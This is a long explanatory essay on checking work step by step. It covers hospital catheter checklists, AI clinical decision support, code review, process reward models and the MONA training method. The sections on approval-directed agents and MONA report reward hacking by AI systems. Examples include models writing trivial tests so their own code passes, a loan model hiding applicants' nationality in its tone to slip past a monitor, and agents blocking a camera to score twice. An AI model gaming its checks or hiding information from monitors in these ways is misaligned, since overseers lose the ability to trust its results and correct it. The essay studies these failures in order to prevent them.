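Patients in intensive care often need a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart. Bacteria that enter the bloodstream through it can cause a fatal infection. Doctors inserted the catheters, but nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore started checking some of the steps.

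The hospital first observed clinicians without intervening, and 31% of those who placed a new catheter followed all the recommended precautions, according to Today's Hospitalist's *How a simple checklist changed one hospital's approach to bloodstream infections*. The hospital then gave nurses a checklist and the authority to stop the procedure if the doctor broke the guidelines. It also trained the staff, put all the equipment on one cart, and had someone ask the doctors every day whether each catheter could come out, according to Infection Control Today's *Simple intervention nearly eliminates catheter related bloodstream*. The unit started with 11.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) and later went nine months without an infection.

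Hospitals across Michigan adopted the method in 2004. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports results from 103 intensive care units. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the reduction was 66%.

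The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, but infections could still have been occurring. A typical unit had about 150 catheter-days a month. At a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average about 0.6 infections in three months and have none about half the time.

The study had no control group. Every unit wanted to take part and to decide when to start, so the researchers could not assign units at random. They also had no infection rates from before the programme for 48 of the 103 units. Among the units with complete data, the reduction was larger, at 85%. But the researchers did not observe whether staff used the checklist correctly, and the units introduced other safety measures at around the same time. The study therefore can't show how much the authority to stop doctors contributed.

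Programmes elsewhere had similar results and similar problems. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that the risk fell by 50% in 18 months after 192 Spanish units joined a prevention programme. In England, the rate in adult units fell by 60% during the Matching Michigan programme, although *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units differed substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

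The English decline may have had other causes. In 11 of the 17 participating units that researchers visited for *Explaining Matching Michigan*, collecting data on infections was the main or only response to the programme. Staff in two units outside the programme already followed the recommended practices too. Infections may therefore have been falling anyway, or measuring them may have been enough to make staff more careful.

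A more recent study, *Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase*, focused on checking itself. Nurses in six intensive care units checked how doctors inserted catheters, and doctors checked how staff maintained them. Infections fell from 10.24 to 6.33 per 1,000 catheter-days. Like the Michigan study, this one compared rates before and after the change, so it has the same main weakness.

The evidence that infections fell is therefore much better than the evidence that nurses' checks caused the fall. But it is easy to see how the checks could have helped. The nurses did not have to know how to insert a catheter, because people who knew which steps mattered had chosen them in advance. Pronovost and colleagues selected five precautions from national guidelines for their large effect on infections and because they were easy to introduce:

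| Precaution | What someone checking it has to decide |
|---|---|
| Wash hands | Did the doctor do it? |
| Use full sterile barriers, such as a gown and a large drape | Is everything in place? |
| Clean the skin with chlorhexidine | Did the doctor use the right disinfectant? |
| Avoid the vein in the groin if possible | Was another vein suitable? |
| Remove catheters that the patient no longer needs | Does the patient still need it? |

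Anyone who watches the procedure can check the first three. The last one requires a forecast of how the patient will do without the catheter, and for this the programme relied on a daily discussion instead of a veto. A nurse did not have to answer the question to make sure that the doctors considered it.

False alarms also caused little delay. If a nurse wrongly thought a doctor had not washed their hands, the doctor could wash them again in a minute. The Michigan rules did not call for stopping the doctor in an emergency, when a delay could harm the patient.

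The checklist covers only a small part of the job. A doctor can follow every precaution and still puncture an artery, and the list doesn't help a nurse decide whether the patient should have had a catheter at all. Relying on such a list makes sense when experts already know which few steps cause much of the harm. For a new kind of task, someone has to identify those steps first, usually by studying many results.

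### AI as a second reader

An AI system can check a clinician's decisions while the patient is still in the clinic. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, published a study of one such system, AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes at several points in the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation if it detected a problem. The clinician decided how to respond.

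*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom and colleagues, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

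AI Consult could not have carried out the visits. It could not examine a patient's abdomen, and it had no information that a child looked unusually tired unless the clinician wrote this down. It could still detect that the notes described one disease and the prescription treated another. In this respect it was like the nurse with the checklist, although it could draw on far more medical knowledge than a checklist contains.

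The doctors who rated the visits had the same limitation, since they also saw only the notes. A clinician warned about missing information may write better notes without giving better care, so some of the improvement in the ratings could come from better documentation. This may also be one reason patients' own reports showed no clear benefit, though most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which makes any benefit hard to detect.

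Newer models know more medicine than GPT-4o, but they can't supply an observation the clinician missed or correct one the clinician got wrong unless they can get the information in some other way.

### What code reviewers comment on

Software companies produce far more review records than hospitals do, because many require a second programmer to approve every change. The reviewer reads the proposed lines, writes comments, and approves the change or asks for another version. An approved change is a step in building the program, and the reviewer is usually a colleague who could have written the change.

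*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the problems found in code reviews by professionals and students. About 75% of them made the code harder to understand or change, as a misleading name or a duplicated passage does, but did not affect what the program visibly did.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found something similar at Microsoft. Programmers most often named finding defects as the main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers classified 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked. The defects reviewers found were mostly small logic errors.

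These figures don't show that reviewers are bad at finding defects, because programmers may have tested the code and removed most of its defects before review. The records contain only the problems that reviewers noticed, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the defects reviewers missed. To measure that, we need experiments with planted errors or a way to trace later failures back to the changes that caused them.

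Bacchelli and Bird also asked programmers what made reviewing difficult. The main problem was understanding the change and the reasons for it. Reviewers who already knew the code could give more useful feedback. This may partly explain why so many comments concern style and structure, which a reviewer can often judge from a few lines.

AI agents now write many of the changes that people review. Companies rarely publish their review records, but open-source projects do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 changes that developers had made with the agent Claude Code and submitted to 157 such projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a matched set of changes written by people. Reviewers asked for no revisions to 54.9% of the accepted AI-assisted changes.

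The gap of seven percentage points is an imprecise measure of how much worse the AI's code was. A project can reject sound code because somebody else has already solved the problem or because the change is too large to review. The developers who used the agent also chose which of its changes to submit, and may have corrected them first, so the acceptance rate reflects their judgment as well as the quality of the agent's work.

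A change approved without revision is just as ambiguous, because the reviewer may have checked every line and found nothing wrong, or may have glanced at it and trusted the tests. To tell these cases apart, a company could occasionally ask a second reviewer to examine an approved change in depth, without saying that it has already been approved. The company would then learn how often careful reviewers object to changes that others approved.

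## Training experiments with human ratings of reasoning steps

AI developers can collect many thousands of human verdicts on single steps and train a model to predict them. Such a *process reward model* can then rate steps that no person has looked at. Experiments with these models test whether ratings of single steps lead to better final results, which can't be tested with hospital and company records.

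### How step labels become a score

People read solutions written by a language model and label each step as right or wrong. Developers then train a second model to predict these labels. The trained model can estimate the probability that each step of a new solution is correct.

To compare whole solutions, the developers have to combine these probabilities into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. Here is how this works for two hypothetical solutions to the same problem:

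| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

One doubtful step nearly halves B's product but barely lowers its average. This suits mathematics, where a single wrong line can ruin a solution.

The product of the step probabilities estimates the chance that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first error in each solution, so the model learned how likely a step is to be correct if all earlier steps are. Multiplying probabilities of this kind doesn't require errors to be independent.

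Multiplying the step probabilities gives long solutions lower scores. Thirty steps with a probability of 0.98 each would have a product of 0.55, about the same as B's, although none of them looks doubtful. This is reasonable if the probabilities are accurate, because thirty small risks add up, but unfair if the model gives even clearly correct steps a probability slightly below 1. In practice, the choice of rule mattered little. Lightman and colleagues' system solved 78.2% of the test problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest step score.

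Developers can use the scores to select solutions or to train the solver, the system that writes them. To select a solution, they have the solver attempt a problem many times and keep the highest-scoring attempt. To train the solver, they can have it propose many candidates for each step, continue from the highest-scoring one, and then train it to imitate the finished solutions.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

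*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. It reports how many final answers were wrong, and how many of the solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. In one such solution, to a problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the right answer.

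Some solvers learned from final answers alone, while others learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written. Each solver then attempted every test problem 96 times, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among the attempts. These are some of the results:

| What the solver learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error (range) |
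|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
| Scores from a reward model trained on outcomes | Reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |

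Solvers that learned from final answers got nearly as many answers right as those that imitated people, but they made far more reasoning errors. More surprisingly, the system in the last row made few reasoning errors even though nobody had rated steps for it.

Uesato and colleagues explain this by saying that the outcome-trained reward model had learned to judge steps. It was trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. They suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn that outcome training may not teach a model to judge steps in tasks where bad steps often lead to good results.

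The ranges in the last column show how uncertain the error rates are. Two people rated each solution. The lower figure counts a reasoning error only if both objected, and the upper figure counts one if either did. For the system in the third row, the range is 2.1% to 22.8%. The raters agreed on 87% of the solutions, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, no better than that of many doctors who review hospital deaths.

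Models trained to imitate human solutions made fewer reasoning errors than models trained on final answers, whether the raters' error rates were averaged or an error counted only when both raters objected. The benefit of training on a reward model's scores is less certain. The average error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5% with this training, but the rate at which both raters objected was 2.1% without it and 2.6% with it. The raters assessed about 200 solutions per system, so the last two rates correspond to only four or five solutions each.

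Raters agreed much more often when they labelled the training data, which came from problems the solver tended to get wrong. They identified the same first mistake 92% of the time, after Uesato and colleagues had removed raters who often disagreed with others. A wrong answer shows that there is a mistake somewhere, often an obvious one, but when the answer is right, raters have to decide whether an odd step is an error at all.

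### Choosing among 1,860 attempts

Lightman and colleagues worked with harder problems, from high-school mathematics competitions, and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained a version of GPT-4 on these labels and used it to select one of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems. The selected attempt had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems.

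This is not the solver's success rate on a single attempt. The solver learned nothing from the labels, and it almost never solved some of the problems. In one hand-picked example, only one attempt in a thousand was right, and the process reward model found a correct one.

The process reward model beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on outcomes, and its lead grew with the number of attempts per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts to choose from for each, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

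The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of supervision used the same solutions, and step labels gave better results with every amount of data. In this experiment, their large process reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels. The results show that knowing where a solution went wrong is useful if the labels are good, but they don't show how good human labels are.

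These results seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who found similar final-answer error rates with step supervision and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains the difference. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and a small number of step labels may do only about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

### When every step is acceptable but the solution stalls

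The first phase of labelling for PRM800K came close to directly testing whether approving one step at a time leads to a good result. Many solutions stalled in long sequences of neutral steps. Labellers could write a step themselves, but only if every candidate was wrong.

The labellers may have judged these steps correctly. They marked them as neutral because they could see that the steps did not help, but the rules allowed a solution to continue from a neutral step when no better candidate was available.

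Suppose a solution reaches a difficult point where only 2% of the solver's proposed steps make progress and the rest are correct but useless. If the labeller sees five candidates at a time, the chance that at least one makes progress is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, so getting past this point would take about ten rounds on average. In reinforcement learning terms, a neutral step has an advantage of roughly zero, so approving fifty of them leaves the chance of success unchanged.

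Rejecting neutral steps would keep the solution short, but the labeller would still have to wait for a useful candidate or write one. A labeller who can't complete the whole task lacks some of the ability needed to write one.

About 85% of the solutions from this phase ended in the correct answer. This is only weak evidence that approving steps is enough, because the labellers knew the answer and could supply missing steps.

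Uesato and colleagues had a related problem when they used a reward model to choose steps. Picking the best candidate at every step, instead of picking among complete solutions, increased final-answer errors by about 1 percentage point with the process reward model and 3 points with the outcome-trained one. When the first author looked at the failures, there was often a point where a valid next step existed but no candidate contained it, so even a perfect judge could not have chosen it. In many cases, all the candidates made the same mistake.

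For the remaining 95% of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had the solver write whole solutions in advance, and labellers read each one until they reached the first wrong step. The labellers no longer decided how a solution would continue, so a useless step wasted only the time it took to read.

The resulting reward model does not need to be good at recognizing progress. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of the problems when they counted neutral steps as good and 77.4% when they counted them as bad. Every attempt already ended in an answer, so the model only had to find an attempt without errors. Someone who has to approve an agent's actions before it carries them out usually has no finished attempts to choose from, so a model that judges only whether steps are valid would be much less useful to them.

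### What the raters already knew

Neither study shows that unaided people can judge steps of problems beyond their ability. Uesato and colleagues' raters worked on grade-school problems and saw a complete reference solution for each problem. Even so, only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as raters. To qualify, they had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions.

Lightman and colleagues did not show reference solutions to the labellers who had passed the screening test, for fear of biasing them towards one method. Uesato and colleagues had noticed a similar problem when they asked raters to correct wrong steps. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution, although the model was following a different valid approach.

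But Lightman and colleagues' labellers saw the final answer, which can make judging much easier. The answer to the fraction problem is 14, so a labeller can substitute 14 for x in any equation the solver writes. The correct line 5x = 6x − 14 becomes 70 = 70, while the incorrect line 5x = 6x + 14 becomes 70 = 98. The labeller can reject the incorrect line without knowing how to solve the problem or how the solver got that line.

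Labellers can also use the final answer to tell whether to look for a mistake. In the second phase, about 87% of the solutions did not reach the correct answer, because the researchers selected wrong solutions that their current reward model scored highly. This made the labels more informative, but labellers usually knew there was an error. Programmers similarly found many more security flaws once someone had told them to look.

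These were sensible ways to produce good labels. To find out what people can judge without such help, researchers could hide the answers from a random half of the labellers, test whether each labeller can solve similar problems, and compare the labels of those who can with the labels of those who can't.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Even if people can reliably rate only easy problems, a model trained on their ratings might be able to judge hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this with the same kind of competition problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They trained solvers and reward models on solutions and step labels from levels 1 to 3 only, then tested them on all five.

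Sun and colleagues' best system solved 52.5% of the test problems by choosing among 1,024 attempts. Solvers of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, got 43% to 46% with a majority vote among 256 attempts. The reward models improved results on the hard problems too, but the 52.5% covers all levels, so it is weak evidence of performance on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues also used the reward model's scores to train a smaller solver, which reached 34.0%. This method did better than training directly on the solutions or final answers to problems of every level.

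Sun and colleagues mainly measured whether the reward model chose solutions with the right answer, which doesn't show that it rated hard steps correctly. The hard problems also came from the same collection as the easy ones and probably required many of the same techniques. Both the solver and the reward model started from a model that had already learned from a lot of mathematical text, so their knowledge of the harder material may not have come from the easy problems.

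Other results suggest that such transfer has limits. Uesato and colleagues tried their process reward model on pre-algebra problems after training it on grade-school ones, and it was no help. Of the answers it chose, 67.7% were wrong, compared with 67.6% for a majority vote. (They had only a small number of labels.)

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger jump, from PRM800K to olympiad proofs. A small model trained on PRM800K chose a correct proof from 16 attempts 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. It accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct. Greater difficulty may not be the only reason for the failure, because proofs are also a different kind of task, with no final answer to compare.

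Sun and colleagues could tell that their method worked because they had the answers to the hard problems. They liken hard problems that have no answer key to open questions such as the Millennium Prize Problems. If a judge failed on such problems, its users might not notice.

### Labels from later success

Human labels are expensive, so researchers also estimate step quality without human judges. They have a solver complete a partial solution many times and count how often its final answer matches the answer key.

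The resulting labels measure the chance of success, which can be high even after an invalid step because a solver may notice the error and repair it. ProcessBench, a benchmark for judges, tests whether they can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports a score of 28.9 out of 100 for a model trained on such labels and 56.5 for a model with the same base trained on PRM800K.

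Setlur and colleagues argue that these labels also mislead a search for good solutions, because they combine the effect of the latest step with the quality of the position it started from. Suppose the latest step in one partial solution lowered its chance of success from 55% to 50%, while the latest step in another raised it from 20% to 40%. A search that keeps the partial solution with the highest chance of success will keep the first one, although its latest step was a mistake. Setlur and colleagues therefore add a reward for progress.

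As they showed, neither a very strong nor a very weak solver can tell good steps from bad ones. One way to get a solver of suitable strength is to give a weak one several attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose it succeeds 5% of the time after a good step and 1% of the time after a bad one:

| Attempts allowed | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
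|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 31 points |
| 500 | over 99% | 99% | under 1 point |

With ten attempts, the difference is easy to detect. With 500, the solver nearly always succeeds, so the two steps look the same again.

Earlier reward models trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome-trained ones by only 1% to 2%. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded progress, the search for solutions became more than 8% more accurate. Training a solver with these rewards improved its accuracy by more than 6% and took about a fifth or a sixth as much data.

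They also proved, and observed in experiments, that a weaker solver can provide ratings that improve a stronger one. This is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee a system more capable than they are. But the weaker solver rates a step by trying many times to finish the problem from that step, with each result checked against an answer key, rather than by judging the step directly. People who can't complete a task could do the same only if they could make many attempts and recognize a good result.

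### Which step is the first error?

PRM800K and ProcessBench both treat the first wrong step as the place where a solution failed. That step can be hard to find because an error may become visible only later. Suppose a student misreads the fraction problem and writes the denominator as 7 − 3x instead of 3x − 7. The algebra that follows is correct and gives x = 14/11. A judge who checks each line only against the previous one will notice nothing wrong until the end, where the numerator is not a whole number. If this judge marks the last line as the error, a model trained on that label will learn to rate a correct calculation as wrong.

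*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses language models as judges to trace such errors back to their origin. A model checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model breaks that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

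On an artificial arithmetic task, this method did slightly worse than an existing step-by-step method on the shortest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) but better on the longest ones (56.5% against 46.6%). An error can affect more later steps in a long solution. Gains on ordinary word problems were uneven and depended on the model.

With one model on medical reasoning, the method found the first error in 40.0% of flawed solutions, up from 27.6%, but it also wrongly reported an error in 29% of sound solutions, up from about 18%. The method needs the next step to judge the current one, so it is better suited to reviewing a finished run than to stopping a harmful action in time.

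Judges can also disagree about the first error because they apply different standards. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got their labels from the proof checker Lean instead of people. They asked Claude models to write ordinary-language proofs of about 17,800 theorems and pair each step with a formal version that Lean could check. The models did not see Lean's output, so they could not correct their mistakes. If Lean rejected a step, another model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the formal notation.

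Lean's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections. In an early audit, a Claude model that did not know the labels disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed proofs whose first failure came from the formal version, which left about 10,600. For each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. A failed formal proof doesn't prove that the step it was meant to represent is wrong, whereas a single reply in chess can prove that a move is bad.

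Despite these false alarms, a small model trained on the Lean labels was a better judge than the one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. On olympiad proofs that people had graded, its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the PRM800K model and 50% for guessing. Current commercial models reached 81% to 85% without special training as judges. When the model trained on the Lean labels chose from 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly more often than random choice.

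The exception was ProcessBench, where the model trained on PRM800K scored 83.0 and the one trained on Lean labels scored 74.9. The researchers think most of this gap comes from different labeling conventions. Their Lean labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. A model that learned the stricter rule would report errors too early. In a related training run, early reports rose from 158 to 379, but the training data also changed, and nobody has examined these reports to check the explanation.

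Mathematicians disagreed similarly about whether the calculus argument with the unjustified limit was a proof. A reward model can therefore look inaccurate because it applies a different standard, and more labels of the same kind would not fix this.

### Rewarding only the result

When a program can check the final answer, developers can train reasoning models without step labels. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in 2025, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its researchers found that process reward models could help choose among solutions, but their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the rewards they use for their current models, so outsiders can't tell how much step ratings still contribute.

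Developers can also train a judge of steps without labels for individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a judge to label each step and give a verdict on the whole solution, but rewards it only for whether that verdict is right. Training on just 3,200 solutions raised one small model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, but it had an older base model, so the comparison doesn't show that human labels are useless.

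The improvement depended on written reasoning. Another version of the model improved by 13.9 points after one pass through the data when it could reason before labelling the steps, but by only 0.7 points when it had to label them immediately. The gains were also smaller for the actions of AI agents, whose success depends less directly on whether each step is correct.

With one older model, predictions about whole solutions improved quickly, but step labels got worse after an early peak. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to recognize wrong solutions without finding the mistake. They suggest stopping the training when the predictions no longer improve and the reasoning gets shorter, which can be checked without human step labels. But they could tell that the model's step labels had deteriorated only because ProcessBench contains labels from people.

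## Training agents on approval of each action

An AI system that learns only from results may learn to get a high score in ways its developers would never have approved. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, if a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute a camera shows a clean floor, it can earn all the points by taping a photo of a clean floor over the lens.

Rating single steps doesn't automatically prevent this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize its total reward over a run. An overseer may give the robot a terrible rating for covering the lens, but hundreds of good readings afterwards can outweigh it.

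In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of agent in an essay also available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. A human overseer, Hugh, supervises an agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arthur gets no credit for later results, except insofar as Hugh foresaw them and included them in his rating.

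This removes Arthur's reason to tamper with the camera, because Hugh would rate that action badly and the readings that follow don't count. It also removes the incentive to pursue strategies that score well for reasons Hugh doesn't understand. Arthur has no reason to begin a strange sequence of thirty actions that would produce a high score unless Hugh sees some merit in the first one, so Hugh doesn't have to recognize the whole strategy as bad.

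Christiano also expects mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do sloppy work, and somebody will probably notice. An agent with a badly specified goal might instead work hard against its users and hide the problem from them.

### Can the agent outperform its overseer?

An agent that only did what its overseer would have done would save labour but achieve nothing new. The argument that an agent trained on approval can do better has two premises: overseers can foresee enough of an action's consequences to rate it, and rating an action is easier than coming up with it.

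Christiano writes that the less capable of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good.

But Hugh can be much better at rating moves than at playing. He can spend hours on a decision that a player has to make in seconds, and he can use computers and assistants. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play Arthur should examine next, and many sensible small decisions may add up to a better move than Hugh could have found. Most of the ratings are predictions of what Hugh would say, so he can oversee many agents. Each agent can also help him oversee a more capable successor.

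In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proved a more precise version of the claim. If each action's rating equals the chance that the overseer would succeed by taking over right after it, an agent that always takes the top-rated action will do at least as well as the overseer. On the climbing wall, advice based on the novices' success rates likewise beat the novices but missed the perfect route.

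The proof is less helpful if the overseer can't do the task at all. An overseer who would fail from every position would have to rate every action at zero. They could instead try to predict how well the *agent* will do after each action, but the theorem doesn't show that they can. For such an overseer, the argument depends entirely on the premise about foresight.

That premise doesn't require perfect foresight, but errors matter more here than in ordinary reviewing because an agent that picks the top-rated action will tend to pick actions the overseer overrates. In the worst case, the losses add up to 2eH, as described in the theory section.

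How Hugh expresses his foresight also matters, because ratings that only show which action is best can teach an agent to gamble. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will drive across, because this is 99% likely to be the best action. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse, the expected rating of crossing falls to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

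The evidence so far supports the premise that people can rate single steps of tasks they cannot complete, but mainly for steps that someone can refute with a short argument. Training an agent on approval requires more, because the agent has to know which of several harmless actions will help.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned Christiano's idea into a training method and tested it. *MONA* stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The two methods train an agent to maximize different sums at each step:

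- ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward for this step + the expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: the reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The optimization is myopic because later rewards don't count. But the overseer considers how useful each step will be for the rest of the task when judging it, so all the foresight rewarded in training comes from the overseer.

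MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the high score requires at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks that make such hacks possible. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and had only two steps. In both, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the model learned about the first.

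In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered all the important cases. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. In one problem, the model had to write a function that checks whether a triangle has two equal sides. If the correct answer to every test is "yes", a program that always returns "yes" will pass them all.

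Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests. Its measured rewards were high, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had lower measured rewards and wrote better programs. MONA avoided rewarding easy tests but did not reward varied ones, so the model's varied tests probably came from habits it already had.

The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

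With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide information about nationality in its tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher labeled for acceptance in the data, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model called this a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the applicant had very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

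The penalty did not cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer runs but was much simpler. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera then detects the box and ends the run. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents that took enough later rewards into account learned to do this, but MONA agents did not. The approval came from a program's record of how well the intended behaviour would go from each position, so it already contained the solution. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task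 well. Even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without hacking.

These results show that MONA can prevent a hack without anyone having to detect it. They show much less about how much useful performance it sacrifices. The MONA models earned less measured reward, but they could have earned most of the missing reward only by cheating, and none of the tasks had an excellent strategy whose value the overseer would have failed to see.

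Farquhar and colleagues expect this drawback in practice. They think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find a move like the one AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the 37th of their second game, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for later systems whose hacks people might be unable to detect.

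MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers. An agent can also gain approval by making its proposal sound better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough to judge accurately. Smaller steps make errors and dangers easier to spot, but they may make progress harder to rate. An overseer can easily see that a single keystroke is harmless, but not whether it will help produce a working program.

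### Where the approval comes from

Reward hacking can return if an overseer tries actions out and observes the results in order to rate them more accurately. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each rewritten application on the decision that a second, unchanging model made after reading it. The first model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, this time to influence the second model.

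They therefore order the ways of producing approval by how much the ratings depend on actual results, starting with the safest:

| How the overseer rates an action | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after it | They can't approve plans that they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | They miss good actions whose use they can't see |
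| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will score well and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent may learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

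Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, because the first requires the overseer to be able to complete the whole plan. Overseers who cannot complete the whole task would therefore have to start with the second. They must predict how a more capable agent's work will continue without seeing the later steps, and the agent will take only actions whose value the overseers can recognize.

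In practice, an overseer could not rate every action during training, so developers would have to train a model to predict the ratings, much as they train process reward models. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the simplest of the three tasks. In the original data, a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the task 91.5% of the time and completed it as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two learned predictors, one of intended behaviour and one of hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the rating.

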